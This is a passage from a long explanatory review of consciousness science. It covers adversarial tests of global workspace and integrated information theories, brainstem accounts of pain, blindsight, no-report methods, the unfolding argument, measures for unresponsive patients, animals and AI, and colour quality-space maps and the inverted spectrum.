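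By design, people saw every picture clearly, so the experiment also lacked unseen pictures for comparison. Showing the pictures clearly meant that nobody could blame a missing signal on a faint stimulus. If people see a face and the activity that a theory requires is absent, that activity is apparently not necessary for the experience. But the design could not show that any activity was sufficient, because information in the posterior cortex might have been there even if people had not seen the pictures.

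Cogitate's second experiment addresses this by drawing people's attention away from some pictures so that they miss them, although these pictures are physically as strong as the others. Pitts's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists early conference presentations of this work and a 2026 poster by consortium members. The poster reports two stages of processing for visual awareness in people who failed to notice things while playing a video game.

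### Interfering with the brain

Cogitate only recorded brain activity, but Gibbons and colleagues plan to alter it in macaques and mice. The animals will see or hear clear stimuli and respond only to certain targets, while fine probes record individual neurons. On some trials, the researchers will disrupt the prefrontal cortex. They will use electrical stimulation in the macaques, and in the mice they will use light to silence neurons altered to respond to it.

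The researchers will then check whether activity further back in the brain still reveals what the animal is seeing or hearing. GNWT's supporters predict that disrupting the prefrontal cortex will affect this information, while IIT's supporters predict that the information will survive. The researchers will keep collecting data until one hypothesis is at least ten times better supported than the other.

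This should give much better evidence about what the prefrontal cortex does, but it will measure information in the posterior cortex, not experience. GNWT's supporters already hold that visual areas can carry information about a picture the viewer is not conscious of. If the information survives, the theory will have failed a test its supporters agreed to, but they could still say that the animal had stopped seeing the picture. The protocol also assumes that the animals are normally conscious of the stimuli.

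INTREPID, another adversarial collaboration, tests ideas closer to the core of IIT. It compares IIT with active inference, which is related to predictive processing, and with neuro-representationalism. Researchers can test IIT's claim about silent neurons by disabling neurons that are already inactive, so that they can no longer fire. According to IIT, the experience should change even though the neurons' firing does not. If only actual firing matters, the experience should stay the same.

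This would be an unusually risky test for IIT, because few other theories make the same surprising prediction. A negative result might still be hard to interpret, because the change in experience could be too small for a person or an animal to report, and the method of inactivating the neurons might also affect their neighbours. In April 2025, Seth, who has a minor part in the project, told readers to watch for results soon.

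### Whether researchers are measuring the right things

Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige think the problem extends beyond any one experiment because several theories make predictions about the same few quantities. An experiment that counts against one theory therefore often counts against its rivals too. For example, Cogitate's failure to find detailed information in the prefrontal cortex also challenges higher-order theories in which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of vision. It does not challenge Fleming's version, in which the content comes from the visual system.

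To see how common this is, they examined 12 theoretical accounts and recorded what each predicted about ten measurable quantities, such as activity in the cortex, signals from inside the body, and whether an experience is pleasant or unpleasant. Six accounts explicitly predicted which cortical activity goes with conscious access, and another three did so on a reasonable interpretation. Far fewer accounts made predictions about most of the other quantities.

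They found a similar imbalance in the experiments. Of the 45 that addressed a theory, 32 used emotionally neutral pictures and four used other neutral stimuli. Eight involved conflicts over control of the body, such as intending two incompatible movements. One concerned sensations from inside the body, and none used pleasant or unpleasant content. Under the loosest criteria, six of 57 experiments used pleasant or unpleasant content.

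The researchers selected the theories and experiments by judgement, so these figures are not estimates for the whole field. They disclose that three of their ten categories overlap with a theory of their own. They also acknowledge that measuring something new will not help decide between two theories unless the theories make different predictions about it. But the near-absence of pleasant and unpleasant content is striking, because pain is the standard example of experience in the philosophical debate.

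In The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), the philosopher Francis Fallon and the psychologist Michael Pitts, one of Cogitate's leaders, suspect that the field is at an impasse because researchers mistakenly accept the common-sense belief that waking life is a continuous stream of conscious representations. They compare experience to ragtime music, with its offbeat notes and uneven rhythms.

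If they are right, part of Cogitate's second question, what keeps a face in consciousness for a second and a half, may rest on a false assumption. People may have only scattered moments of noticing the face, along with a later belief that they saw it throughout. This would explain why so few electrodes tracked the picture's duration. It would not explain why GNWT's prediction of a second ignition failed, unless people also failed to notice the picture disappearing. The proposal is hard to test, because asking someone whether they are still seeing the face makes them notice it again.

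### Pain and the case for the brainstem

Other researchers think both sides of the dispute over the front and back of the cortex are looking too high in the brain. The neuroscientist Marshall Devor has argued for years that pain arises in the brainstem, the stalk that connects the brain to the spinal cord. In *Pain, cortex, and consciousness* (2007), he pointed out that painful stimuli activate parts of the cortex, but electrically stimulating those parts does not cause pain. By contrast, stimulating the visual or auditory cortex can make people see light or hear sounds. Epileptic activity spreading across the cortex doesn't cause pain either, and damage to the cortex doesn't abolish it.

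*Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience* (2025) proposes that experience began with pain, in circuits below the cortex. Recognising a face takes a great deal of computation, which the cortex provides, but pain signals only the need to fight or flee, and that information is available almost as soon as the signal enters the central nervous system. On this account, the cortex evolved later and began sending its results to those older circuits.

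In an August 2026 paper, Devor and a colleague extended the argument to consciousness in general. *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness* (Dolan, 2026) describes some of their evidence. One patient could still feel pain despite extensive damage to the brain areas that supposedly process it. In rats, a minute dose of anaesthetic in one part of the brainstem caused a loss of consciousness.

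Other evidence comes from children born with almost no cortex. In 2004 the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker spent a week with five families who had such children, according to Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* Doctors often classify these children as vegetative, but Merker saw them giggle and later argued that they are conscious. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* reports that surgically removing large parts of the cortex, even a whole hemisphere, had limited effects on consciousness, whereas damage to the upper brainstem abolished it.

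The claim about stimulation has exceptions. *The Perception and Endogenous Modulation of Pain* describes experiments in which stimulating the insula, a region folded deep inside the cortex, caused pain that patients compared to burning, stinging or a cramping muscle. Devor could reply that the insula causes pain only by sending signals down to the brainstem. But someone who thinks pain arises in the cortex could reply that when stimulating other areas doesn't cause pain, the electric current may be too crude to reproduce the right pattern of activity.

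The evidence from damage is also ambiguous. Losing the brainstem may abolish experience because experience arises there, or because the cortex cannot work without it. Patients who lose one hemisphere still have the other. The children are a better test, but a giggle shows only that a brainstem can produce an emotional reaction, not that the child feels anything. Inferring feeling from the reaction takes the same step from function to experience that Chalmers objected to in theories about the cortex.

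Devor and his colleague also use "phenomenal consciousness" in an unusual way. They use it to mean the basic feeling of being a conscious self, which remains when a person shuts out sights and sounds, and they count awareness of particular things as access. Block counts the look of a face as phenomenal too. Devor and his colleague's theory is therefore mainly about why a person is conscious at all, whereas Cogitate investigated what a conscious person sees. The brainstem might explain the first even if the cortex explains the second. So Cogitate's failure to confirm either of the theories it tested is weak support for the brainstem theory, which the experiment was not designed to test.

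### What a final correlate would explain

If researchers agreed that a certain pattern of activity in the visual cortex was the smallest set of events sufficient for seeing a face, the finding would be useful whatever experience turned out to be. Doctors might use it to look for experience in patients who cannot respond, and GNWT in its present form would be hard to defend if the pattern left out the prefrontal cortex. *Methodological foundations for locating the neural correlates of low-level visual experience* argues that a complete account of this kind might not resolve the hard problem but would still be a major advance.

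For physicalists who identify experiences with brain processes, the pattern would be the obvious candidate for the experience of seeing a face. But Miller (2014), in *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness*, argues that scientists want to know what constitutes experience and have no evident way to distinguish that from what merely correlates with it. Looking for the smallest set of neural events sufficient for an experience does not solve this problem, because an event that merely triggers the experience every time is also sufficient for it.

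Chalmers would regard the discovery as evidence for a law linking brain processes to experience. But one correlate would not show how general the law was, for example whether the same pattern in a silicon chip would also come with experience. Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) would care more about the pattern's causal structure than its location.

Illusionists would ask what the researchers had found a correlate of. If it was the process that leads people to judge that their experience has a special inner quality, illusionists would consider the work complete once that process was explained. On McGinn's view, the discovery would leave an explanation of experience as far out of human reach as before.

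## Whether experience can be measured, and in which beings

To find the correlate of seeing a face, researchers have to know when someone is seeing one. No instrument detects experience directly, so they rely on what people report, or on another sign already checked against reports. Sometimes they just assume what the person would report. In *Falsification and consciousness*, Kleiner and Hoel (2021) give the example of an experimenter who shows a red square to a healthy adult and assumes that the adult sees red.

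According to McKilliam, nearly everyone trusts people's reports of their experience in a wide range of easy cases, and disputes begin where reports are doubtful or unavailable.

### Blindsight

The usual view of blindsight, which Block shared, is that patients are right when they say they saw nothing, even though some of them guess correctly what was there. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007) tried to avoid asking about experience. They had a patient known as GY judge stimuli in his blind field and then bet a small or a large sum on being right. He was right on about 70% of 200 trials, but he bet high on only about half of the correct ones. Someone who saw the stimuli clearly would presumably have bet high more often. However, a person who had faint glimpses and disliked losing money could also bet this cautiously.

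The philosopher Ian Phillips thinks that blindsight is conscious but degraded vision, and that patients deny seeing anything because they are reluctant to say yes. A simple model shows how the same weak signal could lead to almost complete denial on one test and good guessing on another. Suppose the signal in a patient's visual system averages 1 when a light flashes and 0 when it doesn't, and varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the patient says "yes" only when the signal exceeds 2.5, they will report just 7% of the flashes. If the experimenter instead asks which of two moments contained the flash, the patient can pick the one with the stronger signal and will be right 76% of the time.

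Caution is probably not the whole explanation. Azzopardi and Cowey (1997) used a measure of sensitivity that corrects for reluctance to say yes, and GY still did better when choosing which of two moments contained a stimulus than when saying whether one was there. People with normal sight viewing faint stimuli did not show this difference. But the measure concerns how much information reaches a response, so it cannot show that GY had no experience.

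McKilliam traces the dispute to two principles that the philosopher Matthias Michel has identified in research on perception. One is that people who can respond meaningfully to a stimulus are more likely to be conscious of it. The other is that people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something. The two principles conflict in blindsight, because patients respond meaningfully to stimuli they deny seeing. Michel trusts the patients' denials over their performance, while Phillips does the reverse. More trials of the same kind would not settle which of them is right.

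### Binocular rivalry without button presses

Even accurate reports create a problem, because making one requires brain activity of its own. Frässle and colleagues (2014) used a reflex to deal with this. When people watch drifting stripes, their eyes follow them and then jump back. The researchers showed the two eyes stripes drifting in opposite directions, and the reflex revealed which direction people saw at each moment. They compared this with a replay in which the stripes on the screen changed direction.

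When people pressed buttons to report the switches, rivalry produced more activity in frontal brain areas than the replay did. When they only watched, most of this frontal difference disappeared, although differences further back remained. Much of the frontal activity in earlier experiments may therefore have come from monitoring and reporting the switches.

This is awkward for global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), but it does not rule out a role for the frontal cortex in the experience, because functional MRI can miss information that individual neurons carry. Kapoor and colleagues (2022) recorded from prefrontal neurons in macaques, again using the reflex instead of reports, and found that the neurons' firing indicated which direction of motion the animal was seeing.

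People who don't press buttons may still notice the switches and think about them. To prevent this, Brascamp, Blake and Knapen (2015) showed each eye a different field of moving dots, but made the fields so similar that people could not tell when their perception switched from one to the other. These switches came with negligible frontal and parietal activity. But if people can't notice a switch, it is hard to say whether their experience changed or only something in their visual system.

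No-report studies still depend on reports. As Kleiner and Hoel point out, researchers first match reflexive eye movements with what people say they see, and then use the eye movements alone. If these movements sometimes followed visual processing that the person did not experience, this method would not reveal it.

### Whether people see more than they can report

In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling showed people an array of letters, such as three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. They typically said they had seen all the letters, but they could name only about four. In other trials, a high, medium or low tone just after the array vanished signalled which row to report. They could then name about three of the four letters in that row. Since they didn't know in advance which row they would have to report, they must have had information about roughly nine of the twelve letters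 when the tone sounded. If the tone came a second after the array vanished, most of the advantage was gone.

Ned Block takes this as evidence that people experience more than they can access at once, an idea known as overflow. On his view, people experience the specific shapes of nearly all the letters, but only about four enter the limited memory they rely on to report what they saw. This would explain why people say they saw every letter, and why they can name the letters in whichever row the tone indicates.

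The objection to Lamme's use of Landman's similar experiment applies here too, since the tone might be what makes people conscious of a row. People may also be partly mistaken in believing that they saw every letter. De Gardelle, Sackur and Kouider (2009) sometimes replaced letters in the unreported rows with shapes that resembled letters, such as flipped letters. People often thought they had seen only real letters, which suggests that they saw fragments and filled in the rest from what they expected.

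Bronfman and colleagues (2014) obtained a result that looks better for Block. People reported letters from one row and judged how varied the colours were in the others. Their colour judgements were better than chance, and making them did not worsen their memory for the letters. But they reported the variety of the colours, so they had access to at least that much. The experiment could not measure whether they also experienced each colour.

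Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige think the difficulty is general and that no measurement can establish a kind of consciousness that occurs without access. They also think the arguments for overflow depend on how one interprets Sperling's partial reports. They mention a compromise in which access comes in degrees, so that a person might have access to a letter's colour but not its identity. They are right about the measurements so far, but overflow could still happen, since people could have experiences that leave too little trace for anyone to detect.

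### When predictions and reports come apart

Kleiner and Hoel argue that relying on reports creates a dilemma for almost every theory of consciousness. They divide the data from an experiment into internal data, such as a brain scan, and report data, such as a button press. A theory predicts the person's experience from the internal data, while the experimenter infers it from the report. If the prediction and the inference disagree, one of them is wrong.

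Suppose a theory holds that a person sees red when a certain group of neurons is active and blue when it is silent. There are four conceivable results:

| Neurons | Report | Theory predicts | Experimenter infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | "Red" | Red | Red |
| Silent | "Blue" | Blue | Blue |
| Silent | "Red" | Blue | Red |
| Active | "Blue" | Red | Blue |

If someone could rewire the brain so that it produced the word "red" while those neurons were silent, the third result would occur and the theory would conflict with the report. Kleiner and Hoel prove that a similar conflict arises for any theory that makes at least two incompatible predictions, provided that the internal data can vary freely while the reports stay the same. For every possible report, the theory's prediction then conflicts with the experimenter's inference about some system. So either the theory is false or no inference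 from report is safe. Artificial neural networks meet the condition, because a programmer can change a network's internal units without changing its output.

A theory could avoid this by making predictions and reports inseparable, for example by defining experience as whatever information is available for report. Then only the first two rows of the table are possible, so no experiment can produce a mismatch. Kleiner and Hoel prove that such a theory is either already false or unfalsifiable. They suggest this may apply to global workspace theory and Graziano's attention schema theory. The criticism seems too strong for GNWT's predictions about ignition, which Cogitate tested, but it applies fairly well to the theory's claim that experience is global availability.

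The first half of the dilemma depends on a demanding view of inference, in which the word "red" is a sign of seeing red in any system that produces it, however the system works. Kleiner and Hoel object to trusting only human reports, because this would make the behaviour of all other creatures worthless as evidence, and because magnetic stimulation might separate reports from the relevant activity even in a human brain. But a sign can be good evidence without being infallible. If an electrode made someone say "red", the word would give little reason to think they saw red, but this would not cast doubt on everyone else's reports.

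Kleiner and Hoel think other sciences avoid the dilemma because they can measure two quantities independently. A physicist can predict the temperature of a gas from the motion of its molecules and then check the prediction with a thermometer. In consciousness research, the physical state of the brain determines both the scan and the report. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the motion of the molecules also determines what the thermometer shows, and someone could rig a thermometer to read 20 degrees in boiling water. The important difference is that physicists can check a suspect thermometer against others, while nobody knows how to check the report of a rewired brain in the same way.

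Kleiner and Hoel see two possible solutions. Researchers could look for theories in which reports constrain predictions without fully determining them, though Kleiner and Hoel know of none. Or researchers could suppose that experience affects physical events in ways physics would not predict, and look for those effects in experiments.

### The unfolding argument

Kleiner and Hoel generalised an argument against integrated information theory (IIT). In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) target theories that identify consciousness with how the parts of a system affect one another, among which they count both IIT and recurrent processing theory. The argument depends on turning a network with feedback into one whose signals travel only forward.

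For example, the two units used earlier to illustrate IIT, A and B, copy each other at every step. If A is on at the start, B will be on after one step and A will be on again after two. In a row of three units, X, Y and Z, Y copies X and Z copies Y, so if X is on at the start, Z will be on after two steps. Someone who sets the first state and reads the result two steps later cannot tell the devices apart. But under IIT, the pair is integrated because it has feedback, while the row has no feedback and therefore no integration. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) describes the same procedure for larger networks. Each passage around a loop becomes a new layer, so the copy needs more layers if the original network runs for more steps.

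Doerig and colleagues then argue as follows:

1. Scientists rely on physical measurements, which in this field they base on reports.
2. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward system that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. No experiment can distinguish the two without measuring their internal workings.
4. Researchers cannot assume in advance that particular internal workings indicate consciousness, because that is what they are trying to find out.
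5. So if these theories allow that the feedforward system is conscious, they are false, and if they deny it, they are outside science.

Doerig and colleagues describe a patient whose surgeon replaces the brain's sound-processing system with a feedforward implant. The implant sends the rest of the brain the same signals as before, so the patient still says that the rain is music to their ears. According to IIT, the patient's experience of sound would have changed or disappeared. In the reverse case, an engineer adds a highly integrated device to a feedforward network and then cancels its effect on the output. Such a machine could report seeing a cat when, according to IIT, it is smelling ham.

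IIT's supporters had already accepted that such systems are possible. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Koch wrote that a feedforward system that behaved just like a human being would be a "perfect" zombie, though it would generally need many more units than a brain. The argument does not depend on this difference in size. In *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019), Hanson and Walker constructed feedforward copies with exactly as many states as the originals, so IIT's measure cannot simply track how efficiently a system uses its memory. Their later paper, *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020), concludes that nobody can test IIT's predictions directly, because the process it identifies with consciousness need not accompany any particular behaviour.

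The most promising reply is to record activity inside the system. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed a noisy recurrent network of four units with 0.28 bits of integrated information and a feedforward chain with none. Given the same input, the two produce each output with the same probability after two steps, so recording only inputs and outputs could not distinguish them, however many trials were run. Recording a single unit inside the network would give 20-to-1 evidence for the right answer after about 17 trials, and recording all four would do so after about four.

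This shows which network is integrated, but not which one is conscious. It also requires access to nearly the whole network. If one of the four units goes unrecorded, the same data can fit values of integrated information up to 1.13 bits apart, when the maximum for a network of that size is 1.21 bits. Researchers who record from a human brain miss almost all of its neurons.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) objects that unfolding preserves a system's outputs but not its mechanism, so the unfolding argument does not apply to theories that base consciousness on how the mechanism would respond to interventions. Doerig and colleagues think that theories about functions avoid the argument because a feedforward network can still broadcast information. But a huge table that stored the right output for every possible series of inputs would also behave like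 a person, without broadcasting anything. A workspace theorist who denies that the table is conscious therefore also has to consider its internal mechanism.

The fourth premise is too strict. If integrated information matched people's reports much better than any rival measure did, that would be some reason to trust it in other systems, even if nobody had assumed in advance that it indicated consciousness. However, all human brains have feedback, so studies of people can show that feedback goes with experience but cannot easily separate the feedback from the functions it performs. Which of the two indicates experience matters most for systems unlike human brains, whose reports are also in dispute.

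Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, add that IIT is self-undermining. If people could report the same things whatever they experienced, their reports would be unreliable, yet IIT's axioms are based on what people find in their own experience. A supporter can reply that each person knows their own experience without reporting it. This may justify the axioms for one person's own experience, but a supporter who claims that everyone's experience has these properties must rely on other people's reports.

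### Patients who cannot respond

Some people with brain damage open their eyes and have periods of wakefulness but do not respond to anyone. Doctors have traditionally called this a vegetative state. Owen and colleagues (2006) scanned a 23-year-old woman who had been in this condition for five months after a road accident. They asked her to imagine playing tennis at some times and walking through the rooms of her house at others. The first instruction activated an area involved in planning movement, and the second activated areas involved in finding one's way. Her brain responses looked like those of healthy volunteers.

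This brain activity lasted for the full 30 seconds of each trial, until the researchers told the patient to rest. Sceptics suggested that the word "tennis" might trigger it automatically, but an automatic response would probably have faded sooner. Monti and colleagues (2010) later asked another patient to imagine tennis to answer "yes" and his home to answer "no". He answered five of six questions about his life correctly, so his brain activity served as a form of report.

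Bodien and colleagues (2024) studied 353 adults with brain injuries at six centres. Of the 241 who gave no visible response to commands, fMRI, EEG or both showed 60 (25%) following instructions such as "imagine opening and closing your hand". This is strong evidence that many apparently unresponsive patients understand what people say to them. Doubting that they have experiences would take much the same scepticism as doubting that anyone else does.

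A negative result means much less. Of the 112 patients who did visibly follow commands, only 43 (38%) passed the brain tests. Patients may fall asleep, lose concentration or have damage that affects their hearing. A person could also feel pain without being able to follow an instruction for half a minute.

The perturbational complexity index does not require patients to do anything. Researchers apply a magnetic pulse to the brain and use EEG to estimate which areas respond at each moment. They record the result as a grid of ones and zeros and measure how much a computer can compress it. The sequence 0101010101010101 shortens to "01 eight times", while an irregular sequence of the same length needs nearly all its digits. In dreamless sleep, the pulse typically produces a simple wave that stays local or spreads uniformly, so the grid compresses well. When people are awake, many areas respond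 in different ways, and the grid is harder to compress. The idea comes from IIT, but the index is not IIT's own measure and is also compatible with other theories.

Casarotto and colleagues (2016) calibrated the index on 150 people, including healthy volunteers and patients with brain injuries who could communicate. A threshold of 0.31 perfectly separated the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones. Dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia counted as conscious because people described experiences afterwards. The researchers then tested 38 minimally conscious patients, who show occasional signs of awareness such as following an object with their eyes. Thirty-six scored above the threshold, as did nine of 43 patients in a vegetative state.

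Those nine may well have experiences they cannot express. There is some reason to trust the index, since it works across sleep, several anaesthetics and different kinds of injury. But the researchers set the threshold using reports, and these patients give none, so the result cannot be checked independently.

### Infants, animals and machines

In infants, researchers look for brain activity that accompanies reported experience in adults. Kouider and colleagues (2013) found a late, ignition-like response to faces in infants aged 12 and 15 months, but it began after about 750 milliseconds, compared with about 300 in adults. In five-month-olds it was weaker and later still. Someone who accepts GNWT can treat the response as a sign that the infants saw the faces. Lamme would consider earlier activity in the visual areas a better guide, so on his view an infant without the late response might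 still have seen the face.

*Consciousness science* observes that few people doubt that dogs have perceptual experiences, although there is no direct way to test this in other species. Some experiments come close to asking animals what they see. Cowey and Stoerig (1995) studied monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side. The monkeys could reach accurately for lights on their blind side, but when they could also press a panel that meant "no light", they usually pressed it for those same lights. This looks like blindsight, and it suggests that monkeys normally have visual experience that is lost in blindsight. Phillips's objection applies here too, since the monkeys may just have been reluctant to report a light.

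Workspace theory is vague about what counts as global, which becomes a practical problem with simpler animals. McKilliam mentions Eric Schwitzgebel's example of the garden snail. Information travels widely through the snail's nervous system and coordinates its behavior. Experiments on people could not easily show whether this is global enough, because human brains are much more elaborate.

Some machines produce fluent reports of experience, but researchers have good reason to distrust them, because a system trained on human writing will reproduce the outward signs of consciousness whether or not anything lies behind them. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth argues that only living things can be conscious. In *Nature* in 2026, Seth, Block and Tononi concluded that "silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious", however intelligent it is. They argued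 that intelligence is different from consciousness, that computation may not be enough for experience, and that on some theories experience depends on what a system is made of. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, replies that the three define intelligence so broadly that it covers the performance of any function. Any capacity researchers measured in a machine would then count only as intelligence, so argument rather than experiment would rule out consciousness. Fleming would rather study functions that accompany consciousness in people, such as global availability and the monitoring of one's own mental states. He is right that the definition leaves experimenters with little to test. But if experience is not a function, as Chalmers argues, that is to be expected, and finding such functions in a machine would not settle whether it feels anything.

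### Whether better measures are possible

McKilliam describes two strategies for cases in which reports are doubtful or missing. One is to test theories against each other until one wins, then apply it to patients, animals and machines. But the experiments that could decide between the theories tend to be ones where it is unclear whether the participant is having an experience. Researchers may then reasonably interpret the result using the theory they already favour, as Lamme and Dehaene do when people miss a face during the attentional blink. McKilliam therefore worries that more testing could increase the disagreement between them.

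The other strategy is to improve the measurements first, as happened with temperature. People once judged temperature only by how hot or cold things felt. They noticed that things that felt hotter also made fluids expand, and they used this to build instruments that worked in boiling water and could correct their sensations. Consciousness researchers could similarly start with people whose reports nobody doubts, and find a group of abilities that appear when those people are conscious of a stimulus and disappear when they are not.

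Ben-Haim and colleagues (2021) tested people and rhesus monkeys with a cue that always appeared on the opposite side from a target. People who saw the cue learned to look the other way and found the target faster. When the cue was too brief for them to see, it drew their attention to the wrong side and slowed them down. The monkeys showed the same reversal, which is good evidence that long and short cues affect their minds in different ways, as they do in people.

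The method might also correct people's reports of their own experience. When people who report mental images imagine something, it affects which picture they see first in binocular rivalry and the size of their pupils. They also react with more fear to frightening stories than people who report no imagery. If someone claimed to have vivid images but showed none of these effects, McKilliam thinks the best explanation might be that they were wrong about their experience.

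This worked for temperature because there was a single thing to measure. Consciousness may be more like an equation with several solutions. Newton's method solves an equation by repeatedly improving a guess. For x² = 1, a first guess of 2 leads to 1, while a first guess of −2 leads to −1. Similarly, researchers who start by trusting what people say about their experience may end up measuring global availability or self-monitoring, while those who start from how well people perform may end up measuring perceptual processing. Each group's instruments would become more consistent, but the two groups would still disagree about GY.

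McKilliam is optimistic about progress but concludes that the field has a serious methodological problem that it isn't clear either strategy can solve. The problem would remain even if everyone stopped asking why brain activity feels like anything. A researcher who hopes only to predict and control experience, as Seth does, still has to know whether an experience occurred.

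## Whether the structure of experience explains its quality

Even a perfect test of whether someone was having an experience would not reveal what the experience was like. People find it almost impossible to describe red, but they can easily say that it looks more like orange than like blue. Researchers can combine thousands of such judgements into a map of how colours resemble one another, then look for the same pattern in the brain. This is probably the most promising way to learn about the quality of an experience from brain data, but it is unclear how much of that quality the map captures.

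### Mapping how colours look

In a quality space, each point represents an experience, and the distance between two points represents how different the experiences seem. *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* describes the usual map of colour, in which hues form a circle, brightness increases towards the top, and colours become more vivid with distance from grey at the centre. The wavelengths of visible light form a line, from about 400 to 700 nanometres, but purple looks similar to both blue and red, so it joins the ends of the line into a circle. The map therefore represents how colours look, not how light varies physically.

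To make such a map, researchers ask people to rate how different the two colours in each pair look. A computer then arranges the points so that the distances fit the ratings as closely as possible. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* that comparing two experiences is easier than describing one. The method could also work for tastes and smells, where the answers are harder to guess. For example, it isn't obvious whether most people would find a dry red wine more like a sweet red or a dry white. Ratings of complicated experiences are harder to interpret, because two faces can differ in size, colour and mood at once.

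Even a rating of how similar two colours look may reflect more than experience. Someone might call red and orange similar partly because they know that painters mix orange from red. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, therefore treat their colour maps as approximations. Exact distances on a map may also suggest more precision than experience has. *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (2023) represents similarity among colour chips with an ordering, which records that one chip looks more like a reference chip than another does, but not by how much.

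### From structural coherence to structuralism

Chalmers linked such maps to the brain with his principle of structural coherence, according to which the structure of experience matches the structure of the information that guides behaviour. For example, the colours we experience vary in hue, saturation and brightness, and the visual system also analyses light along three axes. If the principle is true, a neuroscientist could work out the shape of a person's colour space just from how their brain processes light. Chalmers thought the same approach might reveal something about the experience of bats.

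He did not think it would reveal everything. In his view, what red is like in itself goes beyond any description of how red relates to other colours.

Structuralists make the stronger claim that the quality of red consists entirely in its place in the map. If they are right, explaining the whole map would also explain what red is like. Some support this with the Yoneda lemma, a theorem in category theory, which is the branch of mathematics that studies things through their relations. According to the lemma, an object's relations to all the other objects in a system determine its structure, though they don't distinguish it from other objects with the same structure. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* (Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) uses category theory to define experiences by their relations, leaving aside any internal nature they may have.

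The lemma is true, but it can't show that experiences have no nature beyond their relations. It also locates red by its relations to other colours that someone has already identified, so it does not rule out exchanging many colours at once while keeping every relation the same.

### The inverted spectrum

Philosophers have worried at least since John Locke that two people's colour experiences could be systematically inverted relative to each other. A tomato would look to one of them the way grass looks to the other, and vice versa. Both would have learned to call tomatoes red, so the difference would not show in what they say.

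Similarity ratings can reveal some inversions. Suppose two people both rate red and orange as 1 unit apart, orange and blue as 4, and red and blue as 5. Without labels on the second person's colours, there are six ways to match them with the first person's. Only one preserves all the distances, because each colour has a different pair of distances to the other two. If all three colours were equally far apart, all six matchings would preserve the distances, and the ratings could not show whether one person's red corresponded to the other's red, orange or blue.

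An inversion can therefore go undetected only if the map is symmetrical, and human colour space is not very symmetrical. For instance, the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue. Someone whose experiences of these colours were swapped should find a lemon darker than a sapphire, which nobody with normal vision does.

This makes an undetectable inversion in humans less likely, but does not remove the problem. *Inverting qualia with group theory* mentions Chalmers's reply that aliens might have more symmetrical colour systems. Two such aliens could apparently have swapped colours but identical maps, in which case the map would not determine the quality. A structuralist could answer that there is no fact about whether the aliens' reds are the same. This answer is consistent, but hard to believe for anyone who thinks that each alien's red looks a particular way.

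Even if the structure is asymmetric, the second person's colours could all be unlike anything the first has experienced and still lie at distances of 1, 4 and 5 from one another. The philosopher Keith Allen raises a similar possibility in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*. On his view, someone who sees red differently from other people would see every other colour differently too, even though the structure was the same. Matching two maps shows which of the second person's experiences occupies the place of red, but not whether it feels the same as the first person's red.

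### Matching colour maps without labels

Earlier comparisons usually assumed that a red stimulus gave everyone corresponding experiences, which the inverted spectrum calls into question. Kawakita and colleagues instead had a computer search for the matching between two unlabelled colour maps that made their distances agree best.

Suppose the distances between red, orange and a third colour are 1, 4 and 5 in one map and 1.2, 3.9 and 5.1 in the other. With the right matching, the squared differences are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, for a total of 0.06. If the computer swaps red and orange in the second map, it compares 4 with 5.1 and 5 with 3.9, and the total rises to 2.46. The computer can therefore find the right matching by choosing the lowest total, without knowing any colour's name. There are too many ways to match 93 colours to try them all, so the actual method, Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport,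 gives each possible match a probability.

The researchers collected ratings online from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people. They repeatedly drew groups of 128 people at random and compared the groups' maps. The table shows how often the computer's top match for a colour was the same colour, and how often the same colour was among its top five matches, averaged over 20 comparisons.

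| Groups compared | Likeliest match correct | Correct colour in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Typical and typical | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind and colour-blind | 57% | 95% |
| Typical and colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Expected from guessing | 1.1% | 5.4% |

This is good evidence that the average colour map of people with typical vision is too asymmetrical to match up well in any other way. The result for colour-blind people shows that the method can detect a difference even between broadly similar maps, since the distances in one typical and one colour-blind map had a correlation of 0.66. The matching probably failed because reds and greens lie close together in the colour-blind map. A local difference can upset the whole matching, so a failed match does not mean that colour-blind people's experience is completely different.

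The main limitation is that these were maps of groups. Each person rated at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, and the researchers estimate that a reliable individual map would take more than 4,000 ratings. Averaging could therefore hide a few people with unusual colour experience.

Kawakita and colleagues regard matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. Allen attributes to them the stronger hypothesis that it is sufficient. His objection to that hypothesis is a good one, but Kawakita and colleagues explicitly deny that their results establish it.

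*Comparing color qualia structures through a similarity task in young children* (Moriguchi, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) compares children's colour maps with those of adults. According to Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025), the maps were consistent across ages, although children's use of colour names changes a great deal. This makes it less likely that the maps are just a product of the colour words people have learned.

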